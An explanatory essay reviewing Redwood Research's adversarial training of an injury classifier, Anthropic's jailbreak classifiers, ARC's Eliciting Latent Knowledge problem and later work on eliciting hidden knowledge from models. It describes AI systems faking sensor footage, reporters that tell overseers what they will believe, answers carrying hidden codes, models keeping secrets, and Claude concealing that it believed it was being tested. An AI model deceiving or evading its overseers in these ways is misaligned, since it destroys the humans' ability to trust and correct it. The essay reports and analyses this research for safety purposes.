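*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the finished system. The researchers wrote the stories with GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion parameters that they had trained further on fan fiction. It read three sentences and added one. Their classifier was a version of DeBERTa with 304 million parameters. A continuation counted as injurious if it introduced a new injury to a person or animal, or showed that an existing one was worse than the reader would have expected. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death also counted.

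The training went as follows:

1. Contractors labelled 166,210 snippets, each consisting of a prompt and a continuation. About 10% described an injury. Redwood had picked passages where injuries were likely, since they occur in only about 2.4% of random snippets. It trained a baseline classifier on these labels and treated every "unsure" as an injury.
2. People without special tools wrote passages that they considered injurious but the classifier rated as safe. This added 1,492 snippets to the training data.
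3. GPT-3 paraphrased passages from the previous round, and Redwood kept the versions that the classifier accepted. This added 12,514 snippets.
4. People used a rewriting tool, which helped them edit existing passages and showed how the classifier's estimate changed. This added 4,904 snippets.

People labelled all the new snippets, and many contained no injury. Only 21% of the paraphrases described an injury, compared with 62% of the passages from the rewriting tool. Redwood trained a new classifier after each round. For the final comparison, it removed one ordinary snippet for every adversarial one it added, so that any improvement would come from the kind of data, not the amount.

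Redwood then decided how low a sentence's estimated chance of describing injury had to be for the system to accept it. Contractors compared filtered and unfiltered continuations of the same prompts and chose the better one. If filtering did not reduce quality, they would prefer the filtered version 50% of the time. Redwood chose the strictest threshold at which it was still confident that this figure was above 48%. The final classifier accepted a sentence only if the estimate was below 0.18%. It rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets, but in a separate test on 5,000 prompts, readers preferred the filtered text 49.4% of the time.

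This strictness reduced the quality of the stories so little partly because most fan fiction is not fight scenes, and because a story can continue in many equally good ways. Ziegler told Filan that he would expect a larger drop in quality on a task where only a few answers are good.

### The results

Redwood tested all four classifiers on about 100,000 new snippets, of which 2,447 described an injury. It used the descriptions that the classifiers missed to estimate how often the complete system would still produce a description of injury after filtering.

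| Training data | Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | Estimated failure rate after filtering | Upper end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled fiction only | 2 | 0.0030% | 0.0070% |
| Plus examples from unaided people | 3 | 0.0049% | 0.0100% |
| Plus paraphrases | 2 | 0.0034% | 0.0080% |
| Plus examples from the rewriting tool | 2 | 0.0022% | 0.0056% |

The baseline filter had already cut the failure rate about 800-fold, from 2.4% to 0.003%, mostly because of the strict threshold. Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary text. With only two or three misses, the test could hardly have detected a difference, and Ziegler and colleagues warn that the true error bars are probably wider than those in the table. Even the best estimate is about 20 times one in a million.

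Adversarial training made it harder for contractors to find failures deliberately. With the rewriting tool, they needed 13 minutes on average to find one in the baseline classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 to 44 minutes. Ziegler and colleagues reported a tripling without the tool in the abstract published in the conference proceedings, but the times in their full paper give a factor of 2.2, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 3.5.

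The remaining failures also seemed somewhat milder. One researcher rated ten passages per classifier without knowing which classifier each had fooled. The worst of the baseline's ten implied that a character had lost a hand, while the worst of the final classifier's ten implied that someone's father had died, in a scene set in the afterlife. This is weak evidence because only one person rated the passages, and there were only 40 of them.

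### Redwood's second thoughts

Redwood Research had presented the work in May 2022 as progress towards techniques that might substantially reduce the risk of AI systems that behave well only during training. It also promoted the rewriting tool as about a thousand times more efficient than random sampling. A reader objected that people searching without the tool would also do far better than random sampling. Later timings support this objection, since the tool made contractors less than twice as fast. Another commenter, who had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude and found a doubling, asked whether the project had worked.

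Redwood later called the post's tone "overly positive considering our somewhat weak results" in a note at the top. Ziegler, who posts as dmz, gave a fuller account in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (September 2022). Redwood had hoped to build a system that never failed as far as anyone could tell, but it fell well short. After the paper was finished, a colleague spent about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool and found a passage that described a character's sudden, violent death in plain words. The classifier put the chance of injury at 0.10%, low enough to let the passage through.

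A follow-up analysis showed that the classifier had barely learned from the adversarial examples. With an ordinary cut-off of 50%, it labelled more than 99% of the held-out passages from the rewriting tool as harmless, although most of them described injuries. Ziegler blamed the small model and the small number of examples. He also suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors' passages, which would not help against other kinds of failure.

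He would have run the project differently. Redwood had told contractors to push the classifier's estimate as low as they could while still describing an injury, so they wrote borderline cases. He would instead have rewarded them for finding the worst failures. Redwood also updated the classifier only once while they were using the rewriting tool, so they could keep repeating whatever worked. More frequent updates would have forced them to try other approaches.

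Ziegler's most important criticism was of the task. A weak classifier can let an injury through because it doesn't understand the sentence. A bigger model would make fewer such mistakes, but that would teach researchers little about alignment. The catastrophes that worried Redwood, such as an AI hacking the data centre it runs in and feeding its operators false data, require a lot of skill. An AI capable of that should also be able to learn not to do it. Ziegler would therefore have counted only vivid descriptions of injury, and trained the story-writing model itself to avoid them.

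Many of the failures were probably failures of understanding, the kind Shlegeris had wanted to set aside at the start. The experiment shows that a team that makes a lot of mistakes will not easily achieve high reliability, but Ziegler did not think it showed much about whether a better-run project could succeed. Redwood moved on to simpler tasks that a program could check, but progress was slower than it had hoped, and it gave up this line of work after several months.

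### Was the shortfall predictable?

Outside critics argued in 2023 that the failure was "wholly unsurprising". Researchers had been trying for almost a decade to protect image classifiers against adversarial examples, and the best classifiers still got fewer than half of the images in a standard test right after the images were changed in barely visible ways. Redwood's problem was even harder, because its adversaries could write anything they liked. The critics thought a better literature review and more advice from specialists would have saved time and money.

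Others replied that images were the wrong comparison. Researchers at Meta and elsewhere had already collected examples that fool text classifiers, and Redwood had chosen an easier task than most of them and taken it further. One participant in the project recalled fooling Meta's sentiment classifier by hand in about ten minutes, but needing the rewriting tool to fool Redwood's. Another defender pointed out that Redwood had originally wanted to eliminate only failures that the model could recognise, which might be possible even if general robustness is not. But the project never managed to separate those failures from the rest.

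An academic who advised Redwood argued more broadly that almost any ambitious project looks doomed once it has failed. He thought Redwood had chosen the problem well but should have noticed sooner that its methods were not working. Redwood said it had reviewed the literature and consulted experts before starting. These replies are good reasons to think the experiment was worth trying, but much weaker reasons to think its result should have surprised anyone.

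### Classifiers that guard chatbots

A few years later, AI companies had a more immediate use for such filters. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers that guard a chatbot against jailbreaks, inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards. The classifiers learn from a written set of rules about what content to allow. In automated tests they held up well against varied jailbreaks, including kinds that were new to them. On 5,000 real conversations from Claude.ai, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

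Redwood's filter could reject a quarter of harmless text because it was easy to generate another sentence, whereas a chatbot's users notice when it refuses a reasonable request. Anthropic therefore answered a question that Redwood had left open, whether a classifier can offer strong protection on open-ended tasks with tolerable drawbacks. Its result does not achieve Redwood's 2021 aim. Anthropic was mainly trying to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests, and a system can resist those and still fail on a single request. Anthropic also tested for misuse by people, while Redwood's long-term worry was a model that causes harm on its own initiative.

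## Eliciting Latent Knowledge: a problem studied by proposal and counterexample

Redwood ran an experiment to look for worst-case failures, while ARC looked for them on paper. On 14 December 2021 ARC released *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu on how to get an AI system to tell people what it knows about things they cannot see.

### The vault

The report's example is a vault that guards a diamond. The vault has too many sensors and moving parts for people to operate it well, so an AI system does. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. People rate some of these forecasts, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. The system then searches for the sequence of actions whose forecast the second model rates highest.

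The search may find a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, so that the forecast footage looks perfect. More cameras would help, but a powerful enough search could find ways to defeat those too. The predictor must still have contained information about the trick in some form, or it could not have forecast the footage correctly. ARC calls this information latent knowledge and wants to train an added part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" If people could trust the answer, they could reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked.

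The obvious method is to train the reporter on easy cases. While a weak AI operates the vault, people can see what happened, and the reporter learns to match their answers. The developers hope that it will also answer honestly in cases people cannot judge. But two different kinds of reporter would do equally well in training: a direct translator, which answers using the predictor's internal information about what happened, and a human simulator, which answers with what a person looking at the same footage would believe.

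| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the robber | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The robber openly takes the diamond | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| The robber takes the diamond and fakes the footage | The diamond | No | Yes |

The two reporters differ only in the last case, where people would give the wrong label. Their training scores are therefore identical, and ARC could not say which one gradient descent would find. If a few mislabelled cases get into the training data, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces the mistakes.

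To make this precise, ARC assumed that the predictor and the humans both reason with Bayes nets, networks of variables linked by how they influence one another. A person's network might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag". The predictor's might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space. The direct translator would search those points for the diamond and convert the result into the person's terms. Wentworth hoped selection theorems would show how an agent's world model is organised, but ARC assumed it could be organised in almost any way, however hard for people to read.

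### Builder and breaker

ARC treats the problem as a game. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker describes a possible world in which it produces a bad reporter. The builder must then either argue that this world makes no sense or propose a new strategy. The breaker does not have to show that the world is likely, but the failure must be clear-cut. The question must be about something concrete that the model understands, and the model must give a plainly wrong answer while correctly forecasting the consequences of the right one.

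The builder might first try to get better labels. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the other observers and then records what really happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observers check numbers 12, 17 and 90 and find nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observers now gets the answer wrong. The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a more careful observer who checks all hundred. This reporter gets every training case right but fails when the AI exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows.

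AI assistants could teach people such facts. ARC was willing to assume that the assistants would be honest and very good at science. The breaker could still reply that training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. ARC wants a method that takes only a little more computation than training the system without safeguards. Within that limit, the predictor may learn things that the assistants never manage to explain, and the bad reporter can imitate the best-informed human the limit allows.

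Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since proved a general result about strategies of this kind. They define an honest answer as the one most probable according to the agent's own model of the world. If the evaluators make no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, a training method that accepts any agent that behaves optimally in training may produce one that simulates the evaluators. If the evaluators do make mistakes in training, and the agent can learn the pattern of those mistakes, then every optimal agent simulates the evaluators.

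The theorem is narrower than the title suggests. It does not show how often training would produce a simulator or rule out methods that choose between equally successful agents by examining how they work inside. It also assumes that people and the AI describe the world with the same variables, so it does not address the mismatch that is the focus of ARC's report.

The builder next looks inside the reporter and proposes a penalty on complexity. This might favour the direct translator, which needs only something like a dictionary, over the human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. The breaker answers by making the predictor bigger. If the predictor represents a room as atoms or fields, the rule for counting the people in it could be extremely long. The human model stays the same size, so at some point simulating a person becomes simpler than translating.

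A penalty on computation time looks more promising. The simulator has to infer every answer, while the translator can reuse the predictor's computation. But if the predictor's network has, say, 10¹³ variables, even looking up an answer could be slow. The training questions may also be easy enough for a simulated human to answer quickly, and both reporters could fail on a very hard one, such as decoding an encrypted message. ARC considered this counterexample weaker than the others. It left open whether a clever choice of questions could give the translator a lasting advantage.

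The builder could also penalise a reporter for using results that the predictor computes late. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the robber takes the diamond, but the simulator seems to need the finished footage. The breaker imagines a very competent robber who first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor may not yet have computed whether the theft will happen, but it can already predict that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter penalised for using late results would then say that it is safe.

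### Why ARC wanted a method for the worst case

Real predictors may never be like this, because neural networks do not reason with one tidy Bayes net. Training on easy questions might also produce honest answers to hard ones. Even if that training eventually stopped working, weaker AI systems might have helped people solve the problem by then.

ARC accepted that its examples were simplified, but thought a real network would probably do some reasoning of this kind, among much else. It would be odd if a method that worked on real networks failed in the simple case. ARC's main worry was that a method that works for human-level AI could break down soon after AI passes that level, with little warning and no time to develop another. Working on paper is also fast, since researchers can reject many strategies in the time it takes to test one experimentally.

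These are good reasons to do the research, but they do not show how likely the failures are. The list of defeated proposals would look the same whether human simulators appeared in every large model or in none. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and gave a 25% chance that progress within a year would change ARC's whole picture of the problem.

### The prize contest

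In early 2022 ARC invited the public to take the builder's role. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a winning strategy, with entries closing on 15 February. A strategy had to survive every counterexample ARC had listed so far, so that the breaker would need a new one, but it did not have to solve the problem. ARC suspected that better data would never be enough and encouraged entrants to "open up the black box" by scoring a model's structure as well as its behaviour.

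*ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that ARC assessed 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and awarded $70,000 to eight people. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals. Nobody won $50,000, but ARC's *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000.

Most of the winning ideas tried to separate the translator from the simulator by some property other than agreement with human labels. The most common was to reward the reporter when its answers help a second AI, usually by letting it guess the predictor's internal state. *ELK contest submission*, by Krakovna, Varma and Kumar, describes a version in which the predictor has to work from the reporter's output. A human simulator would then throw away information that the predictor needs. The breaker's reply is that a reporter could hide a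 code in its answers to questions nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon or, sometimes, whether someone has tampered with the camera.

Sam Marks, who won the largest prize of the first round, suggested penalising sudden changes in the answers. For example, a robber might put up a screen with a fake picture in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost identical, so the direct translator's answers hardly change, while the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". But the predictor might store its picture of the world as something like sentences, where inserting the word "not" barely changes the text but greatly changes the meaning. The direct translator's answers would then jump as well.

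ARC was surprised by the quality of the entries and by how many of them repeated approaches it had already considered. The repetition could mean that there are few good ideas to find, but it could also be because the entrants all started from the same report.

### From reading activations to explaining them

Other researchers were already searching for truth in a model's activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) credits Burns and colleagues with finding directions in these numbers in 2022 that tracked whether a statement was true, without anyone labelling the internal states. In 2023 Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models to make systematic errors whenever, for example, the name Bob appeared. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) recounts that simple readouts from the middle layers could often still recover the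 right answer. These results do not rule out a human simulator, because the researchers knew the right answers, and a readout of what a well-informed person would say could also have passed their tests.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned to the more formal question of what it means to explain a model's behaviour. Usually the predictor forecasts a picture of the diamond because the diamond is there. When someone has faked the footage, it forecasts the same picture for a different reason. A method that could detect this difference would not need to rely on the reporter's answers at all. ARC calls this kind of detection mechanistic anomaly detection, and it requires a precise account of what a "reason" is. In 2022 ARC described a paper on the presumption of independence as central to its approach. To presume independence is to treat quantities as unrelated until there is a reason not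 to.

ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from June 2026, illustrates the idea by estimating what share of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds that 520 do. Ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 52%. ARC's method presumes that the share is half and that checking one number gives no information about any other. The 1,000 results therefore change the estimate only for the numbers checked, and the estimate for the whole range becomes 50.000002%.

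ARC calls this kind of estimate mechanistic because it never assumes that unseen cases resemble the checked ones. This matters when a model behaves well on every test but badly elsewhere. The estimate can still be wrong if its presumptions are wrong, but ARC believes there is always a reason that researchers can find and add to the calculation. The post does not prove the independence presumption in this example, but notes that it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis.

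In 2025 ARC made this programme more concrete in *Competing with sampling*. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, on average over random networks of a given design, an estimate computed from a network's weights can be at least as good as one from random samples. ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling for simple networks with random weights. Trained networks are much harder because training builds structure into the weights, and ARC did not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example. ARC also plans to watch networks while they train, since a finished network could in principle be too scrambled for anyone to work out how it operates. Mechanistic anomaly detection is mostly on hold, and nobody has turned it into a precise conjecture.

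This is still an attempt at the worst case, and the survey Shallow Review classifies it that way in its entry *Heuristic explanations*. Christiano gives ARC's latest assessment in *Returning to ARC* (2026), which announces his return as executive director. The plan depends on two claims. He thinks it very likely that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. That estimate is not directly comparable with his 50% from 2021, which had no deadline.

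He still thinks the work is worthwhile because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He also thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

### Test models with secrets

Most recent experiments test something easier, whether an investigator can recover what a particular model knows and won't say. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to keep a secret. One gave hints about a word, such as "gold", without saying it. Another followed a coded instruction in its prompt but would not reveal the instruction. The third gave advice that suited a user of one sex but denied knowing the user's sex. They then gave clues from each model to a smaller model, the auditor, which had one guess at the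 word, five at the instruction, or a choice between male and female.

The methods that worked best in all three settings needed no access to activations. One was to write the opening of the model's reply, for instance "My secret is:", and let the model continue. Another was to have the model write the user's side of the conversation, where its training in secrecy might not apply. Reading the activations also helped the auditor, but less. These methods succeeded in typical cases. The best ones exploited gaps in how the researchers had trained the models to keep secrets, and a more capable model might not have such gaps. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that success against a test model that reveals its secrets easily is weak evidence about future models.

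Other projects are closer to ARC's reporter. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. These oracles could recover hidden information from the secret-keeping models, although they had been trained only on simpler tasks. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one model to describe an activation in words and a second to reconstruct the activation from that description. Anthropic used this system to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. AI investigators using the system also did better than the alternatives at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

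That design closely resembles the most common winning idea of 2022, a reporter that helps a second AI guess the predictor's state, so ARC's counterexample still applies. The descriptions could carry information in a code and mislead anyone who reads them as plain English. The training did not directly reward accurate descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with independent methods. Those checks are reasonable evidence about Claude Opus 4.6, but they don't guarantee that the descriptions would be accurate for a system that knows things no other method can check.

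*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) revives another contest idea, which is to train a model under many labelled levels of oversight and then ask it to answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging. ARC had objected in 2022 that a model could learn to imitate each level it had seen and behave unpredictably at a level that never occurred in training. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) is a research plan for a much larger system that would answer questions about another model, including whether that model has an aim it would not admit to.

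The need for such tools is growing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks to tools that could help within 18 months, while ARC is pursuing full explanations. Neither finding shows that these models reason in terms people cannot translate, which ARC's hardest counterexamples require. But investigators who cannot rely on a model's written reasoning have to get the information from its activations, where they face the choice between translator and simulator that ARC described.
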